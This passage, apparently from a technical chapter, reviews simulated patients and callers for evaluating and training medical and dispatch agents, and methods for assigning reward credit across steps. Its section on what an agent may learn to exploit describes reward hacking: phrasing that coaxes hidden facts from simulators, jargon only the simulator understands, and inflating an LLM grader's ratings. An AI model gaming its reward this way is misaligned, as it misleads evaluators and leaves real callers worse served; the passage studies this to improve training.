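Giving the agent the whole case at the start would remove the need for a caller, but also much of the difficulty. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built simulated general-practice consultations from 2,428 real records and compared versions in which the models received the evidence with versions in which they had to obtain it. When they had to obtain it, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points at the step of questioning the patient and 7.0 at the step of choosing tests.

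### The parts of a simulated patient

A simulated patient or caller usually has four parts, shown here for the abdominal pain call.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Case file, hidden from the agent | Sudden pain at six o'clock, sweating, an aneurysm found two years ago |
| Persona | Frightened wife who speaks quickly and knows few medical terms |
| Disclosure rule | Volunteers the pain, but mentions the aneurysm only if asked about it |
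| Source of findings missing from the file | What to report if the agent asks for something nobody recorded |

The case file often comes from a real record. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort each record into fields and instructed it to leave a field empty rather than guess. They also removed any statement of the diagnosis so that the simulated patient couldn't reveal it.

The disclosure rule is especially important for an agent that must decide what to ask, because a patient who reveals everything in the first reply leaves the agent nothing to find out. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, turned psychiatric case notes into lists of facts and gave each fact a disclosure level. Depending on the level, the simulated patient volunteers the fact, mentions it when the topic comes up, reveals it only when asked directly, or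 holds it back at first because it is sensitive.

Personas make the same facts easier or harder to obtain. Chen and colleagues varied the patient's personality, command of the language, memory and degree of disorientation. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 320 patients about to leave hospital and had language models explain their care to them. A second model corrected any patient replies that drifted out of character, but never corrected the model under test. Distrustful and anxious patients scored lower on the simulation's comprehension questions whichever model taught them.

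### AgentClinic and the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Two well-known clinical simulations handle unrecorded findings differently. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) uses separate language-model agents to play the doctor, play the patient, report test results and check the final diagnosis. If the doctor orders a test that the file doesn't cover, the test-results agent can report a normal result. That is a reasonable guess for most tests, but it can be badly wrong. For example, a man bleeding from a ruptured aneurysm could get a normal blood pressure reading if the file didn't mention his blood pressure.

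Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) introduced the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters that begin with a short summary. A "gatekeeper" model has the full case and reveals a finding only when the doctor, human or machine, asks for it. If the doctor requests a test that the case doesn't include, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case, because a refusal would hint that the original doctors saw no need for the test. But the invented results are only as good as the gatekeeper's medical knowledge.

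If the agent orders a test that isn't on file, Chen and colleagues' simulation reports it as unavailable rather than inventing a result. However, the agent's prompt lists the tests on file for each case. A scan of the aorta on that list would show the agent that a real doctor had thought it worth ordering.

SDBench also charges for information, at $300 for a doctor's visit and typical US prices for tests. Nori and colleagues tested language models with and without their MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost.

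| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | about $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | about $7,900 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

Comparing o3 with and without the orchestrator is informative because both faced the same gatekeeper. The orchestrator cut the cost by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. The comparison with physicians is much less fair. The 21 physicians were generalists who worked without colleagues, reference books, search engines or AI tools. The journal publishes such cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally look things up or refer the patient. None of the cases involved a healthy person, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

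### Consistency with the record

Researchers check simulated patients mainly against the case file, an expert's sense of what is plausible, and the behaviour of real people. A simulated patient can match the file and convince an expert without behaving much like real patients.

Chen and colleagues asked two senior physicians to read 32 complete conversations, two from each of the 16 models they tested. The physicians judged that 96.9% of the patient's turns agreed with the source record and that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of them. They also found that the patient's behaviour matched the assigned persona in 87.5% of the conversations.

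These are good results, but small error rates add up over a conversation. If errors were independent, a patient this consistent would contradict the record at least once in 17% of six-turn conversations. Half of the 32 conversations also used a standard persona, which is presumably easier to play. If all the persona failures came from the other half, a quarter of the difficult patients were out of character.

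*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) checks each of the simulated patient's replies before it reaches the agent. A language model first splits the reply into separate medical claims. For each claim, a program finds the closest entries in a database of medical terms that includes the patient's own record. The language model then judges the claims against those entries and the full record. If it finds an invented claim, the simulated patient has to reply again. The wife could say "his water tablets" if the record lists a diuretic, but the check should reject "his insulin" if the record doesn't mention diabetes.

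Without any check, the simulator invented clinical facts at a rate of 24.2%. Having a model check replies without the database reduced the rate to 17.8%, and the full procedure reduced it to 6.7%. The paper sometimes describes this rate as per reply and sometimes as per conversation, a large difference over a ten-turn call. Even a 6.7% rate could mislead training if an agent were rewarded for acting on an aneurysm that the simulator had invented.

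### Plausibility to an expert

Mohammadi and colleagues had two psychology experts interview simulated patients based on 30 psychiatric cases. For each case, one expert interviewed a patient with a full profile and disclosure levels. The other interviewed a baseline patient, for which the same model received only the raw case notes and an instruction to play the role. The experts didn't know which version they had. They flagged at least one error in 4 of the 30 interviews with profiled patients and in 16 of the baseline interviews. The most common faults in the baseline were artificial speech (12 interviews) and revealing too much (11).

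The experts' first diagnosis was the intended one for 29 of the profiled patients and 24 of the baseline patients. The profiled patients may have been closer to textbook cases, because a language model had filled out their profiles with the diagnosis in view, which Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge can introduce cues. Real patients are often hard to diagnose, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the profiled patients were more realistic.

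Expert ratings are also poor at detecting invented facts. When a physician and a nurse rated the realism of VeriSim's conversations, the version with the full check averaged 4.05 out of 5. The version with no check, which invented facts more than three times as often, averaged 4.18. The difference is too small to mean much, but the inventions didn't make the patients less convincing.

VeriSim is mainly designed to make simulated patients harder to understand without changing the facts. It can give them a poor memory, little medical vocabulary, strong emotions, a habit of rambling, a reason to hide something, or a firm theory about their own illness. Each patient in the main experiment had two of these problems. Across 300 cases, the seven language models playing doctor lost 15 to 25 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, and their conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The researchers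 chose how severe the problems would be, and nobody measured how often real patients have them to that degree. The results therefore show that the models are sensitive to how patients communicate, but not how much accuracy they would lose in a clinic.

### Comparison with real people's answers

An expert who finds one simulated patient convincing can't tell from that one whether the next 50 will be nearly identical. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested for this by comparing answers from 17 language models with those of real people on eight mental-health questionnaires. On one questionnaire, the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day").

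People with the same total score can have very different symptoms. One person with a total of 18 might score 2 on all nine symptoms, while another scores 3 on six and 0 on the other three. Their answers differ by 1 point on six symptoms and by 2 points on three, or 12 points altogether. The researchers averaged such differences over pairs of respondents with the same total. In every comparison with enough data, real people differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did.

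The models tended to give a patient nearly every symptom at a middling level. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, they answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. Even people who were pretending came closer to real answers than the models did. In an earlier study of post-traumatic symptoms, researchers told 39 uninjured students to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often.

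The paper explains this with a limit from information theory. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas contain different information or because the model's answers vary at random. A persona that specifies one of four severity levels carries at most two bits of information, and the models' answers to any one item varied little. The paper's results for seven models on the PHQ-9 show that asking for more variety doesn't supply the missing information.

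| What the model received | Variation, as a share of real people's (median) |
|---|---|
| A severity label | 16% |
| The label and a biography | 23% |
| The label and a statement that people differ | 29% |
| Published personas validated by clinicians | 41% |
| A target total and five real people's answers | 48% |

This uniformity can hide differences between agents. When the researchers gave simulated patients the symptom profiles of real people and interviewed them, the patients lacked 18.8% of the symptoms on average. An assessment agent correctly identified 96% to 98% of symptoms as present or absent, while an agent that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81%. Simulated patients given only a severity label seemed to have nearly every symptom, so the two agents would have scored the same on them. Using real profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation.

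This evidence concerns questionnaires and scripted interviews about mental health, so it may not carry over to emergency calls, but the same thing could easily happen there. A model told only to play the wife of a man with a ruptured aneurysm may well describe all the textbook signs, and an agent could then score well by waiting for signs that many real callers never report.

### Real people on a customer-service benchmark

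Two studies replaced simulated users with people on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to handle customers' requests to an airline or online shop while following company policy. A program counts an attempt as successful if the final database matches the expected one and, on some tasks, the agent also gave the customer certain information. Both studies concern customer service, so they provide only indirect evidence about patients and emergency callers.

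| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, retail only | 165, retail and airline |
| People | About 40 in most groups, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, mostly English-speaking and US-based |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50% on average, because of how the researchers chose the tasks | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator |

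In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with a simulated user, then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points. The agent's overall success rate with US participants was only about five points lower than with the simulator, but the simulator's underestimates on some tasks had partly offset its overestimates on others. For example, with US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

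The first of those differences is probably partly due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs of a task about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were likely just difficult. The drop from 60% to 39% is hard to explain by chance.

The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white American participants who spoke standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A dispatch centre that tested an agent only on simulated callers could miss a similar disparity.

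Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested 31 simulators with the same agent. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people. They tended to be politer than people and to give more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. With four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like conversation, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions.

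Weaknesses in the agent don't fully explain why success rates are lower with people. Both studies asked participants to play a customer, and someone who isn't really returning a pair of shoes may forget part of the request. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. The benchmark's definition of success is also questionable. In the larger study, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the attempts that the program marked as failures.

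### How a cooperative simulator can change the ranking

A cooperative simulator inflates some agents' scores more than others', which does more harm than raising every score equally. Suppose agent P asks one open question and then sets a priority, while agent Q asks four specific questions first. Simulated callers mention everything in their first reply, but real callers often leave something out. The reward is the share of calls given the right priority minus 0.03 per question, the penalty that Murphy and Saenz used.

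| | Agent P (one question) | Agent Q (four questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right priority with simulated callers | 90% | 90% |
| Reward with simulated callers | **0.87** | 0.78 |
| Right priority with real callers | 60% | 85% |
| Reward with real callers | 0.57 | **0.73** |

The simulation ranks P first, although Q is much better with real callers.

There is some evidence that rankings can stay the same when the counterpart changes. In VeriSim, the seven models ranked in the same order with noisy patients as with easy ones. But that result compares two settings of one simulator, and several of the models were so far apart that only a large effect could have reordered them. The strongest model's lead over the weakest grew from 26.5 points with easy patients to 35.7 with noisy ones, so the easy patients had understated the difference.

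Mohammadi and colleagues provide a rare clinical comparison that includes human volunteers as well as simulated patients. Their interviewing and diagnostic system named the correct diagnosis first for 60.5% of 81 simulated patients, against 51.9% for a simpler prompt. In separate interviews with 101 volunteers, the system agreed with psychologists about whether to suggest a diagnosis in 79.6% of cases, against 65.4% for the simpler prompt. The system scored higher in both tests, but they measured different things, and with about 50 volunteers in each group, the second difference could be due to chance.

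Outside medicine, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people on maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements, which is useful for separating good assistants from bad ones but less so for choosing between two of similar quality.

A simulator's realism score may not show whether it ranks agents correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users working with agents on projects such as web apps and games. One fault made the user favour a particular agent, and another made the user approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed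 the agents' ranks. The combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work.

The researchers' measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence because the same team designed the faults. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more informative. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A centre choosing between agents would therefore need to check a simulator's rankings directly. The two tau-bench studies don't allow this check because each tested people with only one agent.

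### What an agent may learn to exploit

Training makes a simulator's weaknesses more serious because the agent can learn to exploit any simulator habit that reliably raises its reward. If simulated callers answer five questions in one turn, the agent has no reason to ask them one at a time, even though a real caller, such as a frightened wife, might answer only the last. ResidencyRL's agent often asked several questions at once.

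An agent could also learn to ask "Is there anything else I should know?" if that phrase makes the simulated caller reveal hidden facts. It could learn to use medical terms that the simulator understands but a real caller would not. If the simulated callers share the agent's reference material, as in DispatchMAS, the agent might never learn to handle unfamiliar wording.

The risk increases if the simulated user also grades the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed exceeded people's by 55% of the rating scale. A reward based on such ratings could train an agent to get higher ratings from another language model without making it better for callers.

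Seshadri and colleagues warn that agents optimised for simulated users may fail with real ones, but they didn't train an agent to test this. A direct test would train one agent with cooperative simulated callers and another with difficult ones, then compare how they perform with real people. None of the studies described here did this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can also make it less realistic overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviours became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

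Using several models as callers would help, since Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the simulator alone moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An agent that had learned one simulator's habits should do noticeably worse with another that was not used in training. However, simulators may share habits, so only trials with real patients or callers could show that the agent's skill carries over to them.

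A dispatch centre could check its simulated callers against real ones before training begins. It could build case files from one set of recorded calls, have the simulator play those callers, and count how often they mention a sudden onset without being asked, answer "I don't know" or ignore a question. It could then compare those rates with the rates in a separate set of recordings. If 90% of simulated callers volunteered the sudden onset and only 40% of real ones did, the engineers would know to change the disclosure rule so that the agent didn't learn to rely on callers volunteering it.

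## Dividing one rubric score among many steps

A rubric gives a whole call one score, but training has to apply that score to each question and decision in the call. GRPO starts from the attempt's advantage. If *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every piece of text the agent wrote during the attempt gets this same number, so training reinforces or discourages all of it together.

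Suppose Calls A to D, the four ways of handling the eighty-year-old man's call, form one group. Under the original rubric, their rewards have a mean of 9.5/15 and a standard deviation of 2.5/15. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the weight on the dangerous error raised from 5 to 11.

| Call | Reward | Advantage | Reward, heavier penalty | Advantage, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
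| A: good, but gives no instructions for the wait | 13/15 | 1.4 | 19/21 | 1.3 |
| B: never checks breathing, then makes the dangerous error | 6/15 | −1.4 | 6/21 | −1.3 |
| C: thorough, then makes the dangerous error | 10/15 | 0.2 | 10/21 | −0.5 |
| D: checks breathing, then sends a fast crew | 9/15 | −0.2 | 15/21 | 0.5 |

The original rubric wrongly scores dangerous Call C above safe Call D. GRPO adds a separate problem by applying each call's advantage equally to all its steps. It reinforces Call C's low priority as much as its question about the onset of the pain, and it discourages Call D's check on breathing along with everything else in that call.

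The heavier penalty corrects the ranking, but training still applies each call's score equally to every step. It now discourages Call C's good questions as much as its error, and it reinforces everything in Call D, including the rush to dispatch before confirming the address. No change to the rubric can fix this while each call gets a single score.

Some of these mistakes cancel out over many calls, because a useful question tends to appear more often in good calls than in bad ones. But longer calls take more attempts to show this pattern, and a useful question that often precedes a bad decision may never get proper credit.

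### Having the grader cite the steps

A grader that fails an attempt on one criterion can often point to where the attempt went wrong. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses that information to reallocate the advantage among the steps. A language model writes criteria for each task after reading the agent's attempts, and the program drops any criterion that no attempt failed. The model then grades each attempt and cites the steps responsible for each verdict.

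If *p* passed criteria and *f* failed criteria cite step *j*, the step's quality *Q* and its new advantage *a* are

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j+f_j}, \qquad a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *n* is the length of the step and *N* is the total length of all the steps. The weight *w* equals *Q* when the attempt's advantage is positive or zero, and 1 − *Q* when it is negative. Good steps therefore get the credit in an above-average attempt, and bad steps get the blame in a below-average one. The attempt's total influence on training is unchanged, and making a step longer doesn't increase its influence.

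Suppose Call C has five steps of equal length: the agent confirms the address, checks breathing, asks about the onset, sets a low priority and gives instructions. The grader cites each step once and fails only the low priority. Under the original rubric, the advantage of 0.2 becomes 0.25 for each of the four good steps and 0 for the low priority. Training no longer reinforces the error, but it doesn't discourage it either, because a step's advantage can never have the opposite sign to the call's. Under the heavier penalty, the low priority gets −2.5 and the good steps get 0. Reallocation works well here when the score ranks the calls correctly, but can only limit the damage when it doesn't.

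The method's own scoring rule would rank the calls incorrectly. It subtracts the number of failed criteria from the number passed, then divides by the number that apply, weighting all criteria equally. Calls A and C would tie at 0.6, and Call D, which is safe, would come last at −0.2.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which the agent completes tasks by writing code. Before this training, the model completed 69.4% of the tasks in one test set. The table shows the results after training with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

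| | Fixed rubric | Rubrics written during training |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per attempt | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Advantage reallocated to steps | 81.9% | 85.3% |

Training on the benchmark's own pass-or-fail tests gave 80.0%. Reallocation added 3.2 points with the task-specific rubrics and 0.8 with the fixed one. Each setting had only one training run, and rewarding attempts at random raised the score to 74.0%, so I would not put much weight on differences of a point or two.

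The fixed rubric gained little because its criteria soon stopped distinguishing one step from another. If an attempt passes every criterion, all its steps have the same quality and there is nothing to reallocate. Uniform results like this made the method inactive on 76.4% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 48.1% with the task-specific ones. A dispatch centre with a good general rubric could have the same problem as its agent improved.

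The evidence about each step is also thin, with a median of one citation per step. In one logged attempt, two steps got the highest possible quality because a single broad criterion that cited six steps had passed. Gandhi and colleagues did not check the citations against human judgement, and they acknowledge that crediting the wrong steps can still improve a model.

### Crediting a turn with the progress it makes

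A program can also estimate how close the agent is to success before and after each step and credit the step with the difference. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search through documents to answer a question. It measures the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. The copy does not judge the agent's work, so the measurement shows only whether the evidence has made the answer easier to predict.

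Let *d* be the remaining gap, which shrinks towards a small constant as the correct answer becomes certain. The credit for the next turn is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap earns a credit of 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. If the gap goes from 2.0 to 1.0, back up to 1.6 and then down to 0.8, the credits are 0.69, −0.47 and 0.69. They add up to 0.92, the same as going straight from 2.0 to 0.8, so the agent can't accumulate credit by taking detours.

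A search may return only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the next two turns' credits. They add this to the usual GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.2, so the final answer still counts most.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.2% of questions correctly before training, 30.0% after plain GRPO and 35.6% with the added credit. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. When the added credit used too long a look-ahead, the smaller model scored only 28.9%, worse than with plain GRPO.

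The method doesn't need a grader for the steps, but it does need a short correct answer. A simulated emergency call has one, because the designers know the right priority. But the credit for a question would depend on how the caller happened to reply. Suppose the man's aorta has ruptured, and the agent sensibly asks his wife whether he is sweating. If she says he isn't, the correct priority becomes harder to predict, and the agent loses credit for asking. The frozen model also has to recognise which facts matter. If it doesn't treat sudden onset as a danger sign, the question that reveals it gets no credit.

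### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress can change the agent's objective. If an agent received 0.1 for each relevant fact it gathered, it could raise its score by asking questions long after it should have sent an ambulance.

Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, is a way of avoiding this. The designers choose a potential, Φ, that scores the situation, and the extra reward for a step from situation *s* to situation *s′* is

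$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the task's discount on future rewards. With γ at 1, the extra rewards cancel over the whole call except for the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every ending has a potential of 0, the total is the same however the agent handles the call, so the best policy stays the best. The potential must depend only on the situation, and the discount must match the one in the task. medR's reward for sepsis treatment has this form, apart from its charge for treatment.

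Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each fact the agent has learned. An agent that learns six facts gains 0.6 along the way, and one that learns two gains 0.2. Both lose these gains when they set the priority, because the final state has a potential of 0. If the designers leave out that last deduction, the first agent keeps 0.4 more than the second for asking four more questions, while Murphy and Saenz's penalty of 0.03 per question deducts only 0.12.

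Under plain GRPO, shaping that meets the conditions leaves every advantage unchanged, because it adds the same total to every attempt at a case and so raises the group's average by the same amount. It can help only if the algorithm also gives each step its own advantage. Tao and colleagues use per-step advantages, but their method isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, because they don't deduct the final value and their look-ahead keeps the shaping terms from cancelling exactly.

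### Three clinical tasks with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz tested an extra reward of this general kind on agents that question simulated patients. They used the diagnostic and blood-thinner tasks and a third in which the agent decides whether to renew a prescription. They could compute the best policy exactly for all three. That policy accounts for how each possible answer would change the best action and stops when no question is worth asking.

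Training on the final result alone made the agent commit too early in every task. The diagnostic and blood-thinner agents started from the untrained model, while the prescription agent had first learned from demonstrations.

| Task | Questions before → after | Score on high-risk patients before → after | High-risk patients in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.160 → 0.098 | 2 of 60 |
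| Blood-thinner dose | 2.8 → 1.4 | 0.396 → 0.627 | 6 of 60 |
| Prescription renewal | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.195 → 0.032 | 7 of 60 |

The higher score in the blood-thinner task reflects the aggressive treatment described earlier. In the prescription task, the demonstrations had taught a careful procedure. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, mostly by dropping questions.

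Murphy and Saenz then added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\sum_t (H_{t-1}-H_t)$$

*U* is the value of the chosen action, *n* is the number of questions, and *H* is the entropy of the possible conditions, which is 0 when the condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. λ controls how much the credit counts. The credit applied only during training, and every model took the same test without it.

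The method doesn't divide credit among the steps, although the paper calls it "credit-assignment GRPO". The program adds the credits to the reward for the whole conversation, and every step still gets the same advantage. When the changes in entropy are added up, only the first and last entropy values remain. Nothing is deducted at the finish, so the credit amounts to a bonus for ending with less uncertainty. Murphy and Saenz don't claim that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

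In the table of diagnostic results, "near-best" is the share of moderate-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's score. It measures what the model can do occasionally, so it overstates reliability.

| Training | Average score | Near-best, moderate risk | Score, high risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 26% | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final result only | 0.285 | 38% | 0.098 | 1.8 |
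| With credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 | 67% | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Questioning and deciding trained separately, best version | 0.329 | 63% | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| The same, at the end of training | 0.304 | 74% | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The second and third rows average three training runs. The best evidence for the credit is the result for moderate-risk patients, since there were 35 of them. The gain in average score is small, and scores from runs with and without the credit overlapped. The table includes only two high-risk patients, so it doesn't support the claim that the credit protects people in danger. One of the three runs without the credit stopped handling one of those patients well, and none of the runs with it did.

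The credited models also asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions. The formula may be partly responsible, because an alarming answer can increase uncertainty. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an emergency at 3%, and hearing that the pain was sudden raises it to 40%. Entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.67, so with λ at 0.2 the most important question of the call receives −0.11, more than three times the usual penalty for asking a question. A reassuring answer to the same question would have earned a little credit. The agent can recover the loss by asking until it is sure, but its total credit for the call can't exceed 0.03. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding the chance that a question changes the best action, which would come closer to what a dispatcher cares about.

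### The cost of asking too much

Training questioning and deciding separately produced the opposite problem. One phase rewarded the agent for gathering evidence that revealed the patient's condition, and another for choosing the right action from that evidence. The best version asked 4.4 questions, compared with 3.9 for the best policy, and the share of low-risk patients it could handle near-optimally fell from 48% to 4%. Murphy and Saenz chose that version by its results on the test patients, so its score on high-risk patients is inflated. By the end of training, the agent had lost its advantage on those patients but still asked the extra questions.

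The blood-thinner task shows how sensitive the agent is to λ. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions there.

| Credit λ | Questions | Attempts with one question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33. With λ at 0.1, it earns 0.033, just over the 0.03 penalty for asking. With λ at 0.2, it earns 0.066, so asking yields a net gain even when the answer can't affect the treatment.

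The average number of questions is misleading at λ = 0.1, which Murphy and Saenz describe as the best-calibrated setting. If the agent asked one question in 62% of attempts, it must have averaged about 5.4 in the rest, out of only six findings it could ask about. The figure is about the same with λ at 0 and at 0.2. The credit seems to have changed how often the agent asked nearly everything, without teaching it when to ask more. Each setting had a single training run, and asking could improve the score in this task by at most 0.075 over always choosing the same treatment, so a benefit would have been hard to show.

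### Gaps in the demonstrations

Better credit assignment can't help with behaviour the agent never tries, such as emergency treatment in the experiment without high-risk demonstrations. Murphy and Saenz also ran a milder version that kept 30% of the high-risk examples. This model chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled attempts, so reinforcement learning had some attempts to strengthen. They tested it on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk.

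| Model | Average score | Score, high risk | Near-best, high risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the biased demonstrations | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Then credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Then separate training | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 4.3 |

In the first row, the model's good overall average is misleading. It could handle every high-risk patient in at least one of 12 attempts, but its typical attempt at those patients was poor. Both training methods made the typical attempt less bad but nearly eliminated the very good ones. Asking less, or asking about everything, was apparently easier for the agent than learning the rare procedure properly. This strengthens the case for finding or staging rare emergency calls before reinforcement learning starts.

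### Separate credit for finding and using evidence

An agent can ask the right question and then ignore the answer. It can also guess correctly without asking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, show why GRPO handles both cases badly. If a fraction *p* of the *n* attempts in a group found the evidence, the total advantage of those attempts is

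$$\sum_{\text{found}} A_i = \frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is their accuracy minus the accuracy of the attempts that didn't find it.

Suppose four of eight agents ask about a history of aneurysm, and three of them set the right priority. The other four guess from the man's age, and all are right. Δ is then −0.25, and the four agents that asked have a total advantage of −1.5. Training makes agents less likely to ask the question because guessing happened to work for this patient.

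Liu and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a search agent with the usual method. Its accuracy rose on all seven sets of questions, but on one set the share of correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9% as the agent increasingly answered from memory.

The remedy adjusts the advantage separately for searching and answering. If an attempt with an advantage of −1 found the evidence but answered wrongly, the penalty for the useful searches shrinks to as little as −0.95, and the penalty for the answer grows to as much as −1.10. A correct answer that didn't use the available evidence gets slightly less credit than usual. The correction never exceeds 10% and never changes the advantage's sign. Training collapsed when the correction was unbounded.

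With a three-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of correct answers supported by evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 46.3% to 52.6%. These gains are surprisingly large for such a small correction. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the correction always favouring useful searches, whereas the ordinary credit for those searches largely cancels out between successful and failed attempts.

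The method needs the correct answer and a test of whether the agent has found the evidence. The researchers check whether the answer appears in the retrieved text, and treat every search up to the first match as useful. The match could be a coincidence, and an earlier search might have contributed nothing. A simulated caller's case file would support a similar test, such as whether the agent learned of the aneurysm before setting the priority. But someone has to decide which facts are decisive, and in a real call, several different combinations of facts may be enough to set the priority.

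### A critic trained on sparse real outcomes

Outside a simulator, there may be no correct answer to compare with, and the real outcome may arrive late or not at all. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records of people working with coding agents to train a "critic", a model that predicts whether a piece of work will succeed. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declared the work finished.

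For each segment, a language model labelled up to 24 features, such as "misunderstood intent" or user frustration. Domain experts had reviewed and refined the feature definitions. The researchers most wanted to know what share of the agent's code survived in the final version, but this outcome was available for only 4% of segments. If 80 of the 100 lines written in a segment remained, the segment scored 0.8. The critic learned to predict the features for every segment and the outcome where it was available.

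A dispatch centre has a similar mixture of data, since reviewers could label any recorded call but hospital outcomes may exist for only a few. The study suggests those few outcomes are worth obtaining, because critics trained only on benchmark tasks were close to guessing on real outcomes, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.48. On benchmark tasks where the choice among eight attempts made a difference, the trained critic's pick did 15.9 points better than a random one. Stopping once the critic rated an attempt good enough gave a gain of 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts.

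These gains come from choosing among finished attempts, so they don't show what would happen if an agent were trained to raise the critic's score. The critic also scores whole segments, so it doesn't identify which step inside a segment deserves the credit. Its outcome measure can also be unfair to early work, because code that helped the user discover what they wanted scores 0 if a later segment replaces it.

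### Omissions, repairs and joint effects

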